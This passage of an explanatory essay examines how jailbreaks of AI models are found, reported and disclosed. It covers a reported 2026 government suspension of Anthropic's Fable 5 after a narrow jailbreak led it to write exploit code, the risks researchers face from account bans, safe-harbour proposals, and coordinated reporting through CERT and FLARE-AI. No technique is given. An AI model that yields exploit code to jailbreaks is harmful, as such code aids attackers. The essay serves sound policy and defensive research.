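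On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. The order applied even to people who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter didn't explain the national security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

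The company said that day that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It didn't mention that Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them. But Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that Amazon's concerns centred on this ability to write "proofs of concept", according to people familiar with them. Security teams use such code to understand and fix flaws, though attackers can use it too.

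On 30 June, Anthropic gave a fuller account, saying that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, had found the same vulnerabilities. It also said that at least eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. Officials could still have worried that someone would get more dangerous help by using the technique on harder problems. Anthropic said that the technique hadn't exposed any abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards considered them extraordinarily strong.

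Moussouris read the report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Her expertise makes her judgement more credible, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report. Few others could compare the finding with the government's response, so secrecy also made it harder for Anthropic to defend itself.

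The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with its new, stricter classifier, although users had already complained that the original safeguards were too strict (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*).

Pliny the Liberator publicly made a separate, disputed jailbreak claim the same week. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes different examples, involving chemistry as well as cybersecurity. Anthropic traced the government's order to Amazon's report.

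### How the suspension changed the stakes

Since June 2026, developers have had to consider that even a narrow jailbreak could get their best model taken off the market. This gives them more reason to find jailbreaks before release, but also more reason to keep quiet about any found later. A company also has more to gain from reporting a rival's weakness to officials than to the rival. Jassy's reported concerns weren't specific to Anthropic, but another company could use the same route less scrupulously.

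Reporting a jailbreak privately no longer keeps it from the government. Anthropic has promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. This makes it harder for Anthropic to conceal a serious finding, but people who fear another suspension also can't avoid that risk by reporting to Anthropic instead of posting on X.

In July, Pliny said he had a universal technique but would withhold it because he feared more model bans. The fear makes sense for someone who wants people to have unrestricted access to AI models. If publishing a jailbreak would bring him $10,000 worth of recognition, but he valued continued access for himself and his followers at $100,000, a 10% chance of a suspension would cancel the benefit. Before June, he could expect the developer to block the technique, but probably not to withdraw the model.

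Keeping a jailbreak technique secret prevents others from copying it, but it doesn't help the developer fix the weakness and it prevents outsiders from checking that the technique works. Someone who announces a jailbreak without revealing the technique can gain some of the fame of publishing it with little risk of being disproved, so such an announcement is weak evidence about a model's safeguards.

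Governments don't always respond this way, even to more serious findings. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reported in July that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. It also reported that the model went public as the US government lifted its limits on access. Officials had restricted GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release, so they may have had more time to assess the danger than they had with Fable 5. But a searcher would struggle to predict from these two cases what a report might lead to.

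### Legal risk and account bans

Searchers who lack permission take a more personal risk. Even a well-meaning search usually breaks the developer's usage policy, and the terms of service let the developer close the searcher's account or sue. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

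A ban can harm a researcher much more than having to abandon one search, because they may need the same account for all their other work on the model. Suppose someone values continued access at $20,000 and a search carries a 5% chance of a ban. This adds $1,000 to the expected cost of the search. In the earlier example of a $35,000 bounty, that would double the cost and raise the chance of success needed to break even from 5.1% to 10.2%. People who search outside a bounty face the same risk with no prospect of a reward.

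Fear of a ban also affects what people study and whom they tell. Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers, describe people who wait to see what happens to others before starting their own work, choose harmless attacks over dangerous ones, or share their results only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among the group and their colleagues, so they don't show how common the problem is. Akgul and colleagues' survey of bug hunters suggests that people outside academia also worry about legal action.

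US criminal law has become less of a threat to researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, to charge people for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. But the policy covers security flaws, and getting a chatbot to write hate speech may not count as finding one. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

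### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow their disclosure rules. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend those people's accounts. The proposal covers any behaviour that the usage policy normally forbids, not only security flaws. In return, researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid causing harm, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's summary, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

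The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal may send the same prompts. One solution is for universities or non-profits to vouch for researchers in advance, so that developers can't choose only friendly ones. Another is for developers to suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a clear way to appeal. Vouching avoids interruptions, but it would do little for an anonymous hobbyist with no connection to a university. An appeal could help hobbyists, though only after a suspension had interrupted their work. Neither solution protects attackers just because they call themselves researchers, which partly answers Zhou and Hui's concern that attackers can exploit a loosely worded safe harbour.

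Developers already had programmes that gave selected researchers access, but Longpre and colleagues considered them inadequate. Their reasons were that acceptance could depend on knowing someone at the company and that applicants without connections might never get a reply.

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing. Anthropic's disclosure policy, last updated that same month, gives only partial protection. The company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into its websites and software, but it excludes adversarial testing of its models. It welcomes jailbreak reports by email but does not clearly extend the promise to the people who send them. Anthropic's security bounty had much the same rules in May 2026, and the company remained the sole judge of good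 faith.

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, refrain from legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim over the authorised work. Each organisation can authorise testing only of systems it owns or controls, so someone who tries a technique on five companies' models is fully covered only if all five have adopted the safe harbour. HackerOne named no adopters in its announcement.

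### British government advice

In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute gave cautious support to public programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advised developers to define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. They also advised developers to review their safeguards and deal with the weaknesses they find before opening a programme, which would reduce duplicate reports.

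The agencies also want reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique identification numbers. This would help the triage team. It could also help finders under secrecy agreements if developers gave them the numbers, since a dated number would show who reported a jailbreak first without revealing the technique.

The agencies warned that handling reports can take a lot of work, that a developer needs good basic security before starting a programme, and that having one doesn't automatically make a model safer. They left several questions open, including what incentives to offer and how public the programmes should be.

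They thought open programmes bring more varied submissions, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage (quoted in Parsons, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*). They suggested that a hybrid might work best, with anyone able to participate but trusted testers getting extra access. Parsons, an executive at the bounty platform Intigriti, adds that many researchers learn their skills in public programmes, so restricting entry could limit the future supply of testers.

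A hybrid would also address one of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaints, that people who aren't accepted into a biology bounty, or won't sign its agreement, have no safe way to report what they find. A developer could share its harmful test questions only with vetted participants and still give everyone else a secure place to send a jailbreak.

### Telling every affected developer

When a technique works on several companies' models, reporting it to only one company leaves the others exposed. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and disclose how often they use it.

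Some members have less reason to share than others. If jailbreaks transfer mostly from well-defended models to poorly defended ones, as attacks did in Gray Swan's contest on indirect prompt injection, the developer with the best defenses has the most useful information to offer but gains the least from what others share. It might still share if it feared that an attack using a rival's model would lead to restrictions on the whole industry.

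Sharing doesn't by itself give the finder a larger reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, with bounties that the developers fund together. If five developers each valued a report at $20,000, none would pay more than that alone, but together they could offer up to $100,000. The clearinghouse would grade reports more independently than a developer would, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and later help the finder publish with credit.

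The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It passes reports to the affected companies, arranges a period of secrecy while they work on fixes, and then publishes advisories, so no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

Researchers have started connecting AI reports to this system. Longpre and others argued that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security flaws. They tested their ideas with hundreds of red teamers at DEF CON, then set out the infrastructure and practices needed for outside reporting. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) describes the result, a free tool called FLARE-AI. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate there that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more, most of it spent filling in forms.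 At $50 an hour, an eight-hour day of this work would cost the finder $400, and it usually brings no extra reward.

FLARE-AI has only six required questions and up to 30 optional ones, and it prepares a single report for all the organisations the finder selects. When it launched as a demonstration in July 2026, it could send reports directly to only a few of those organisations. Experts at the CERT Coordination Center and a related AI team will review the reports they receive and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also issue the public identification numbers that security teams use to track software flaws.

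Telling more organisations about a jailbreak increases the risk of a leak. If each of 12 recipients has a 2% chance of leaking it, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. A coordinator could reduce the risk by first telling developers only what kind of weakness to expect, then sending the full technique only to those whose models prove vulnerable. The coordinator would need permission to test all the developers' models to find out which are vulnerable.
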